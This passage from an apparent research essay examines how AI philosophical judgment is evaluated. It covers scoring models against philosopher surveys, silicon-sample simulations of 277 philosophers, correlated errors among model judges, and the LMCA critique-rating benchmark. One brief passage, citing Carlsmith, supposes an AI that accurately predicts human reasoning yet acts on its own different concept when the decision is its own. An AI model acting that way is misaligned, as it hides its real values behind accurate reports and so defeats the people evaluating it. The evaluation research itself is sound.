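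An evaluator testing whether the AI can report what philosophers think should keep "other", because philosophers' indecision is a fact about the profession. "Other" makes less sense as a target for the AI's own credences, since being 30 percent confident in "other" isn't a view about Newcomb's problem. An undecided philosopher is presumably unsure whether to take one box or both, and an AI that imitated that philosopher would divide its confidence between those two options.

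A third choice is whether to score questions separately or together. Of the 1,531 survey respondents with usable answers on both God and free will, 167 favor both theism and libertarianism. An AI that used only the totals for each question and assumed the answers were unrelated would predict about 62. It would get a perfect score on each question separately but lose 0.11 bits per philosopher on the two together.

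The survey's 1,785 respondents are too few to estimate the full joint distribution, since forty yes-or-no questions allow about a trillion combinations of answers. But the evaluator can show the AI some of a philosopher's answers, ask it for probabilities on the next question, and repeat. The logarithmic scores from these steps add up to the score for the whole set of answers. This is close to what the best teams did with annotators. It tests whether the AI understands which philosophical views support one another.

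### A separate conclusion for each stance

An AI could say what follows from each rival view instead of blending the views into one set of probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to whether AI systems are conscious. Human researchers built that model, but an AI could write philosophy in the same format.

The model contains 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that makes information available throughout the system. Others are informal, such as judging a system by whether talking to it feels like talking to a person. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 observable properties. The model uses these estimates as evidence about 20 broader features, such as intelligence and self-modeling.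 Each stance has its own weights for how strongly each feature indicates consciousness. Every stance starts with a one-sixth probability that the system is conscious, which the model updates using Bayes' rule.

For the large language models of 2024, the median result ranged from 0.02 on the stance based on similarity to living organisms to 0.57 on the one based on cognitive complexity. Four stances ended above one sixth and nine below it.

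Shiller and colleagues also combined the stances. The result was 0.08 whether they weighted the stances equally or by how plausible 13 experts found each one. The choice of stance changed the result by a factor of nearly 30, but the combined figure doesn't show that disagreement.

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that these models had an 8 percent chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the arbitrary starting probability. They put more trust in comparisons, such as their finding that the evidence against consciousness is much weaker for the 2024 models than for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *The Economist* used their model with updated data in August 2026.

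An essay on Newcomb's problem in this format would set out what causal and evidential decision theory each recommend. Both camps agree on what those recommendations are, so an evaluator can grade them against an answer key. If the AI also assigns weights to the theories, the evaluator can score those separately against the reference distribution.

Someone still has to choose the list of stances. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is incomplete, and a list drawn from existing theories will omit any new one. How the list divides the theories also matters. Two of the 13 stances are versions of recurrent processing theory, so that theory counts twice if all stances are weighted equally.

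It can also be unclear what a stance implies. Theories of consciousness developed for humans don't specify how strictly to apply their requirements to a machine. Shiller and colleagues tested their model on humans, who are known to be conscious, and one stance gave a probability of only 0.60. They attribute such low figures mainly to a shortage of good indicators. Newcomb's problem allows a similar check, because both theories recommend taking two boxes when the predictor does no better than chance. But their agreement in that case doesn't help a user decide which theory to follow when the predictor is reliable.

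### What a good score is worth

The case for scoring an AI against the distribution of expert opinion is that it discourages false certainty and hidden partisanship. An AI that presents two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as settled misleads its users about the state of the debate. If it slants every essay slightly toward two-boxing, individual users probably won't notice, but an evaluator who collects a thousand essays will.

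The benefits of this target depend on what the evaluator scores. Scoring the AI's reports of expert opinion detects neither slant nor overconfidence, since an AI can recite the survey results and then argue for the same answer every time. Scoring a sample of its essays detects a consistent slant, but an AI whose essays were all dogmatic would still pass if their conclusions came in the right proportions. Only scoring the AI's credences discourages overconfidence within each essay.

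Credence is also where the target is hardest to justify, because the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. The same vote can support two-boxing at odds of 1.25 to one or 21 million to one, depending on how correlated philosophers' errors are. The two-boxers' share alone doesn't determine which odds an AI should adopt.

Averaging the philosophers' own credences is a reasonable policy for someone with no other information, but that average equals the share who favor a view only if every philosopher is certain. Among those who took a side on the existence of God, 78 percent favored atheism. If each of them, atheist or theist, were 80 percent confident in their own view, their average credence in atheism would be 67 percent. The survey's answers are too coarse to give the real average.

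Critics can also object that the target is only a sociological fact about philosophers. A good score shows that the AI knows what philosophers think, which is useful in a tutor or a research assistant but isn't the same as being good at philosophy. The score is also a poor test of that knowledge on evenly divided questions. Not knowing what philosophers think worsens the score by only 0.01 bits on Newcomb's problem, compared with 0.92 bits on whether there is an external world we can know about. The score therefore reveals the most about the AI's knowledge on questions with a large majority, where the evaluator needs the score least.

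The survey results are also public, so a model trained on text from the web has probably seen them, and it can present them as its own credences as easily as it can report them. Evaluators could instead ask philosophers new questions after the model's training has ended, or score the AI on combinations of answers that nobody has published. Both take more work than looking up a table, and a good score would still show only that the AI knows what philosophers think, not that it knows which answers are right.

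Because of these objections, a large divergence is more useful as a sign that the AI's answer needs checking than as a score. An AI that is 90 percent confident in two-boxing disagrees with most philosophers, but it may have a good reason, which the evaluator can ask for and judge. Training the AI to minimize the divergence would penalize it for any view that few philosophers hold yet.

### If there is no independent answer

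The objection about sociology assumes that philosophers are trying to discover something that doesn't depend on them. Carlsmith allows that they may not be, and gives the example of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case, but people could still care about extending them in a way that is recognizably their own. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science.

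If that is right, the answers depend partly on facts about people, so measuring those facts is relevant. Dictionary editors also study how people use words, and that doesn't make their work merely sociology.

A survey would still measure the wrong facts, because it records what people think now rather than what they would endorse on reflection. Different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, so Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do with the question of whose values it should have.

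Suppose some people would still take one box after unlimited reflection, others would still take two, and nothing else makes either choice correct. Each answer would be right for the people who would endorse it. A credence of 39 percent in two-boxing would no longer make sense, because there would be no further fact to be uncertain about. The AI would instead need to work out which choice a particular person would endorse after reflection, given that person's starting points. This is closer to steerable pluralism than to matching a distribution, and testing it would require following people through a great deal of reflection.

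Carlsmith also distinguishes between being capable of human-like philosophy and being disposed to do it. He expects advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default, so the disposition is the greater worry. An AI might predict perfectly how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case, and then act on a different idea. An evaluator would find this problem only by examining how the AI reasons and acts when the decision is its own, because its reports of human opinion would be accurate.

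## Whether language models can stand in for a panel of philosophers

Expert panels are slow. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people with legal training each needed more than an hour to label the philosophical leanings in a single court case. A philosopher grading essays on Newcomb's problem would hardly be faster, so evaluators may want to have a language model answer as the philosophers would. Researchers call a set of such simulated answers a silicon sample. If silicon samples were accurate, an evaluator could get a thousand opinions on a new essay in an afternoon.

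### Simulating 277 philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for philosophers, using 277 philosophers who display some of their views on PhilPeople, an online directory. For each philosopher they wrote a persona prompt that gave the person's university, doctorate, specialties and interests, but none of their views. A language model then answered the 100 questions of the 2020 PhilPapers survey as that person. Shi and Haupt coded the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with "lean toward" at 0.75.

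The study used six models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also used a seventh, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained further on philosophers' answers.

| | Variance per question | Strongest link between background and view | Variance explained by six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
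| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

The simulated philosophers disagreed less than the real ones. Claude gave the same answer for all 277 personas on ten of the questions. The models' answers also depended more on background. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between a background trait and a view was 0.29. In GPT-5.1's answers, the strongest was 0.93, between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the "biological view" of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. Six principal components also captured more of the variation among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones, so the simulated disagreements varied along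 fewer dimensions.

Shi and Haupt conclude that the models produce an artificial consensus and apply stereotypes, and that silicon samples are inadequate wherever the disagreement among experts matters.

Further training gave mixed results. Llama was trained on 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers, each paired with its reverse, to prefer the real answer. Afterwards, the overall mix of strong and weak correlations between questions was closer to the human one, and the divergence fell from 0.155 to 0.062. But that measure doesn't account for which questions are correlated with each other. On specific pairs of questions, the match with the human correlations only rose from 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be perfect.

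After training, the model's answers were less varied, and on 15 questions every persona gave the same answer. Some of the missing variety may be in answers that the researchers discarded. The trained model replied with a "combination of views" 2,312 times, up from 686 before training. The researchers counted these replies as invalid because the prompt did not list that option, although the real survey let philosophers combine views.

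### What a good guesser would do

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer instead of sampling among several. Each persona's answer was therefore something like the model's single best guess, and best guesses vary less than people's actual answers, even when they are based on complete knowledge of the group.

The law of total variance explains why. Let Y be a philosopher's answer and X the philosopher's profile. Then

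Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term on the right measures how much the average answer varies between profiles, and the second measures how much philosophers with the same profile differ. If a guesser gives the expected answer for each profile, the guesses have only the variation in the first term. They therefore vary less than the philosophers' answers, unless the profile determines every answer.

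Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 percent favor theism, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Suppose there are 1,000 philosophers, 40 of them specialists, and theism is scored as 1 and atheism as 0. Someone who knows these percentages exactly could guess each philosopher's view by giving either the expected answer (0.78 for specialists, 0.17 for others) or the most likely one (1 for specialists, 0 for others).

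| | Variance | Correlation between specialty and answer |
|---|---|---|
| The philosophers | 0.157 | 0.30 |
| Expected answer for each | 0.014 | 1 |
| Most likely answer for each | 0.038 | 1 |

A model that knew the distribution perfectly would thus show two of the study's three symptoms, low variance and an exaggerated link between answers and background. It would probably show the third too, since guesses based only on a short profile can differ in fewer ways. Lower variance is mathematically guaranteed only for expected answers. A model that has to pick from a list comes closer to giving the most likely answer, which often lowers variance too but is not guaranteed to.

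By this standard, the models may have varied too much. The variance of the expected answers divided by the variance of the real answers is the share of the variation that the profile explains. A single trait with a correlation of 0.29 explains about 8 percent. Several traits together would explain more, but the models' variance was 42 to 69 percent of the philosophers'.

The low variance could also reflect cautious wording, since more than half of Qwen's answers were "lean toward". The variance is 0.25 when philosophers are evenly split between accepting and rejecting a view, but only 0.0625 when they are evenly split between leaning toward it and leaning against it.

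To find out whether a model knows the distribution of answers, researchers would have to ask for it directly, for example by having the model state the probability of every answer for each persona. They could then add the variance within personas to the variance between them and compare the total with the human variance. This could make a large difference, because models describe distributions much better than they sample from them.

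### Gaps in the human data

The human data in the comparison are also weak. The 277 philosophers had answered only 19.1 percent of the questions, or about 53 answers per question. If philosophers had skipped questions independently, only about ten of them would have answered any given pair, and a correlation based on ten people has too large a margin of error to be of much use.

This matters most for the components. Bourget and Chalmers report that the first two components explain 12.3 and 8.8 percent of the variance in the full survey. Shi and Haupt mention that six components in that analysis explain at least 2 percent each, so together the six must explain at least 29 percent, which is within the models' range of 28 to 34 percent. The two analyses may have treated skipped questions differently, but the 22.4 percent figure is a doubtful benchmark.

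The strongest correlation in the sample, 0.57, is unreliable too. With 53 answers per question and about 9,000 combinations of trait and view, chance alone would probably produce a correlation above 0.5 somewhere. For the same reason, the fact that correlations were slightly stronger on average in the sample (0.099) than in the models (0.077 to 0.091) means little.

Even the variance depends on how one codes the answers. Shi and Haupt's project page, which uses a different option to represent some questions, gives a variance of 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. The models vary less than the philosophers under both codings, but the size of the gap changes.

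### What survives

The most convincing result concerns the philosophy of biology. The full survey reports no significant tendency for specialists in that field to hold the biological view of personal identity. Yet four of the models predicted one, with an average gap of 43 percentage points between specialists and others. Someone who knew the real distribution would normally make the same guess for both groups. The obvious explanation is that the models linked the field to the view because their names are similar.

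Theism is different. Shi and Haupt count GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 between specializing in the philosophy of religion and accepting theism as a match with the human pattern. The model got the direction right but treated a strong tendency as nearly a rule. Best guesses exaggerate tendencies in this way, so the exaggeration isn't evidence of ignorance. In a third case, which falls between these two, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the models put the gap at 69 points.

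The models were also poor at predicting individuals. On arguments for theism, the question that divided the sample most, their typical error was 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the sample's average answer for every philosopher would have given an error of 0.41. On whether other people have minds, which almost everyone in the sample accepts, the models' error was 0.11, against 0.04 for guessing the average. An evaluator wouldn't know the sample's exact average in advance, but the published survey gives a good estimate of it. So on these two questions, guessing that estimate for everyone would have been more accurate than using the models' predictions from the profiles.

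The weak match between human and simulated correlations is harder to interpret. Claude did best, with 0.156. The human correlations are so noisy that even a perfect simulation would have scored well below 1, and the study has no second group of philosophers from which to estimate how far below.

### Close averages, different people

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera 2025) reports a more favorable result. It used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements were about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, and included "Electrons exist" and "Our most successful physics shows us what the world is really like." GPT-3.5-turbo then rated the same statements in the role of each of the 535 respondents.

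The simulated and real average ratings were close, differing across the 30 statements by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about equally well on the physicists, at 8.6 and 8.5. The close match for physicists isn't trivial, because their prompts contained only facts such as their field and experience. The philosophers' prompts also stated their position in the realism debate, which reveals much about how they would rate the statements.

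But the real ratings were more spread out on every statement, with a standard deviation that was larger by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The simulated ratings formed a bell curve around the middle of the scale, whereas the real ones were either spread evenly across it or clustered at one end.

If half of a panel rates a statement 0 and the other half rates it 100, the average is 50. The average is also 50 if every panelist answers 50. An evaluator who compares only the averages can't distinguish a sharply divided panel from an indifferent one.

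The simulated people also held more coherent positions than the real ones. They more reliably accepted the realist statements and rejected the opposing ones, or the reverse. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark that one might provocatively call the machines better philosophers for it. Even if that is right, the added consistency makes them worse stand-ins for philosophers who are less consistent.

Matching the percentages on every question isn't enough either, because the joint distribution of answers can still be wrong. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this in two general surveys of Americans. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from real people to the nearest simulated person. Their score takes this distance for people who were hard to match and divides it by the same distance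 among real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group resembles the real one as closely as another sample of real people would.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
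| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than a statistical method that draws each answer independently, ignoring correlations between answers. The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers were being matched. When the researchers used the same data to correct the language models' percentages, the models did better than the independent method but did not beat the one that includes correlations.

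Their study also addresses the temperature problem, because it sampled the models' answers. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed no model's score by more than 0.033. Larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly did better than smaller models from the same families but still did worse than the correlations. So at least for the general public, randomly sampling a language model's answers does not realistically simulate a population.

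PhilPapers publishes both percentages and correlations from its survey, so an evaluator could simulate philosophers' answers to the survey's questions without a language model. That wouldn't help with a new question or essay, where a silicon sample would be most useful.

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 language models with 45,983 answers that leading economists had given to 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the economists, but did worse when the economists were divided. Some decline is expected, since a narrow majority is hard to predict. But a similar decline in philosophy would affect most of the questions for which anyone would convene a panel, because philosophers are divided on them.

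### Several models instead of one

An evaluator could ask several models for their own opinions instead of having one model play many people. Because the models come from different companies, they might disagree in useful ways.

Language models don't disagree with one another much. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to various models, and most of them often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. They also favored vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas 48 percent of philosophers think it permissible to eat both animals and animal products.

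Newer models show a similar pattern on other questionnaires. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 119 positions about human nature, knowledge, morality and similar subjects. The models agreed on about half of them. No human figures exist for this questionnaire, so we can't tell whether people would agree less. On a second questionnaire, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, the models' answers were closer together than those of the 5,171 people who had taken it. The prompt "You are a philosopher" changed few answers on the first questionnaire and had no effect on the second.

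Agreement among the models would be welcome if they were right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked whether they were, using tasks where the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first.

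On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of experts, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

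When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Having them reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies.

Using the same method, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide as much information as four to six independent ones, so people also share mistakes, but less often than models do. The tasks were not philosophical, but models that share mistakes about the meaning of two sentences probably also share mistakes about decision theory.

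A silicon sample drawn from one model is probably worse. If the simulated philosophers' errors also had a correlation of 0.39, all 277 of them would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent opinions. Giving them different personas might lower the correlation, though Kohli did not test this, and using the same model for all 277 might raise it.

### Reading philosophy instead of voting on it

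Zheng and colleagues had three annotators trained in law and legal philosophy answer 14 questions about each of 220 United States Supreme Court opinions. The opinions came from 110 cases, and half were written for the majority and half in dissent. One question was whether the opinion treats law as inherently connected to morality (natural law) or as valid because it comes from the proper authority (legal positivism). The annotators could also answer "hard to say". Ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, did the same task.

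Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time. The models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another, and the same questions were hard for both. On the five questions where the annotators agreed most, at 76 to 81 percent, the models agreed with them 75 to 79 percent of the time on average. On the hardest question, about formal versus substantive equality, the annotators agreed with one another 51 percent of the time, and the models agreed with them 48 percent of the time.

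Every model also answered "hard to say" more often when the three annotators were split, and most often when all three gave different answers. This pattern is the opposite of an artificial consensus, but it doesn't reproduce the split, because a model that can't decide differs from two annotators who confidently disagree. An evaluator could still use the "hard to say" answers to identify the essays that most need human readers.

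The models did much better here than as imitation philosophers, probably mainly because of the task. The annotators had to decide only whether a particular judge was relying on natural law theory, not whether the theory is true, and the evidence was in the text. An evaluator could ask models similar questions about an essay on Newcomb's problem, such as whether it assumes causal decision theory or misstates the dominance argument. The result is a reason to test this with philosophers, but it can't replace that test because it comes from only three annotators and one country's law.

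The second half of the benchmark comes closer to simulating a person, because the models had to predict how an unnamed judge would answer the central question of a case. Each case appeared once for the majority and once for the dissent, so a model with no information about the judge would be right exactly half the time. Zheng and colleagues then added a profile of the judge's philosophical leanings, which the models had compiled from the judge's earlier opinions. Average accuracy rose to 62 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71 percent. Most of the improvement remained after the researchers removed the judge's political leaning from the profile.

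Shi and Haupt's personas described a philosopher's career but included nothing the philosopher had written. They cite an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which models given interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Anyone simulating a decision theorist's reaction to an essay should therefore supply that person's papers rather than their job title, then check the simulation against the real decision theorist on essays that neither has seen.

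## Grading arguments instead of conclusions

An evaluator who can consult real philosophers still has to decide what to ask them. They will split over which choice is right in Newcomb's problem, but one-boxers and two-boxers may well agree on whether a particular objection to two-boxing is any good.

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this idea. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob considers replying either that it clashes with most people's intuitions about trolley cases or that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is true, but people can still assess Bob's replies. The trolley reply challenges a more central part of the theory, though it depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. The infinity reply is harder to dispute, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited the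 theory to finite cases. Because the grade depends on what Alice wrote, Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to grade in context.

They also point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but two philosophers can agree that an argument deserves a chapter without agreeing on how well it succeeds. Philosophers' ratings of an argument are a more direct test of whether they agree on that.

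### What the raters did

The version of the dataset that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. A position is a claim or argument on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety, and a critique is a text meant to refute it. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, including 946 from Emery Cooper and 211 from Caspar Oesterheld.

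A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Raters gave their first rating without seeing anyone else's. Except in an early period, they also did not see who or what had written the critique, though they could often recognize a language model's style. If they later changed their minds, the dataset included both ratings.

Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater judges |
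|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem |
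| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose a philosopher argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true, that either would establish Z, and that Z is therefore 75 percent likely. Refuting X would reduce the probability of Z from 75 to 50 percent, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the attack only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, errors and padding to reach the overall score.

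Several rules help keep the rater's own verdict out of the grade. A critique that only expresses disagreement scores low. Raters also have to imagine a reader who finds the position compelling and has not yet thought of any objections. An appeal to authority has no strength, so citing the PhilPapers survey would have none as an argument. The rubric's example is objecting to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, only on the grounds that most philosophers reject it.

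### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, or that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The defense of this position is that both premises are factual, since the first is that somebody holds certain beliefs and the second is that those beliefs are true.

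According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 makes no moral claim, because Aunt Dahlia could hold the belief it describes even if nobody ought to do anything. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

According to another critique, the problem is premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

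Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is". An evaluator who graded only conclusions would have to give them the same mark, but the raters put them at opposite ends of the scale.

Claude Opus 4 called the critique of premise 1 excellent and gave it an overall score of 0.9, writing that the premise "smuggles in normative content." Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

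The example is weaker evidence that opponents can agree. A defender of the Aunt Dahlia argument thinks premise 2 is factual and would presumably not give full marks to a critique that contradicts this. All three raters seem to have thought the argument fails. To support the thesis, raters have to agree about a critique when they disagree about its conclusion.

### Turning grades into a score

Cooper and colleagues evaluate a model by having it rate the same critiques. Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, asks whether the model puts two critiques of one position in the right order. Let r₁ be the human's overall score for the better critique and r₂ the score for the worse one. Then the loss is

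- 0 if the model also prefers the better critique
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if the model rates them equally
- r₁ − r₂ if the model prefers the worse critique

Cooper scored the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 1 and 0, so ranking them in the wrong order gives a loss of 1. Doing the same with two critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. Losses are averaged over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

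This measure depends only on which critique the model scores higher. If a model gives the bad critique 0.9, it loses nothing for giving the good one 0.95, half a point for giving it 0.9, and a full point for giving it 0.8.

A second measure compares the scores themselves. Writing Δ for the difference between the human's score and the model's, the loss is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

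If the human gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with half the weight. Centrality and strength are multiplied together because raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something trivial.

On the critique of premise 1, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, by 0.9 on the product and by 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset.

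### How closely the raters agreed

To test how well raters agreed, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique, not because others disagreed.

On the critiques that everyone rated, the raters' first scores differed from the final average by 0.064 to 0.149 on the second measure, and their final scores differed by 0.044 to 0.065. Scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.153, only slightly more than the first scores of the furthest human rater.

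These figures slightly favor the human raters, because each rater's final score is included in the average. Each person's distance from the average of the other five raters is about 20% larger, which raises the final range to roughly 0.053 to 0.078. GPT-5 had no influence on the average, so it gets no such advantage.

When raters disagreed widely, it was most often because they read the text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Most of these disagreements shrank during the discussion until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. For one critique, raters who disagreed about whether the conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is consistent with the thesis, but the evidence comes from only one critique.

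Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. Another was about an intuition. The third concerned a proposal to give every district the same ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree on how far this objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who made the proposal would have known about it and accepted the drawback.

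Discussion may have made the raters agree more without making their ratings more accurate, since people in a meeting may give way for social reasons, whatever their instructions say. AI judges have a similar problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a grading rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

Some evidence suggests that the meetings were not the main cause here. Before the discussion, and before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings on the test set. This alone reduced her distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but reported that they helped little compared with looking again. The improvement is partly circular, because her revised ratings contributed to the final average. Still, it suggests that many of the initial differences were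 slips that a second reading could catch.

### The rater ceiling

If experts differ somewhat in their grades, even a perfect judge can't match all of them. The rater ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach, given how far the human raters differ from one another. Cooper and colleagues estimated it by scoring the other raters against Cooper's first ratings as if they were models:

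| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5 was therefore worse at predicting Cooper's grades than any of these three people, but not by a huge margin. The true ceiling is probably higher than the table shows, since the second raters also made mistakes that a better judge would avoid.

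The lowest loss a model can reach also depends on how carefully the experts worked. Cooper and colleagues treated the final average on the test set as the truth and estimated that a perfect judge would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against her rechecked ones. A model that seems to have reached the ceiling may therefore only have reached the limit set by hasty ratings.

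By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, a model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The estimated ceiling is about 85.

A simple model shows why the ceiling on a correlation is higher than the agreement between two experts. Suppose each rating is the critique's real quality plus an independent random error, and let R be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality. Two raters will then correlate at R with each other, but a judge who makes no errors will correlate at √R with either of them. A ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to an R of about 0.72.

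This matters for claims that a model has reached expert level. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts graded 72 research ideas, and their grades had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's grades had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, so the model agreed with the experts as well as they agreed among themselves. But if the experts' errors were independent, a perfect judge's grades would have had a correlation of about 0.75 (√0.57) with theirs.

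If the errors are not independent, R is misleading. A taste that all the raters share will look like quality, because it makes their grades go up and down together. A model could then reach the ceiling by learning that taste.

### Newer models and trained judges

Models have improved since GPT-5. In the 2025 comparison, the weighted pairwise error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model that did about as well as Opus 4 a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations did not use the same critiques.

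*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines LMCA with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. On LMCA alone, the best models were still well below its ceiling, but the trend suggested they would start to approach it in about a year.

Developers can also use the ratings for training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen to predict the experts' scores, which closed about half the gap to Opus on critiques Qwen had not seen. Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Before training, Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the model-written critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or less, compared with 10 percent of equally bad human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such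 a high score.

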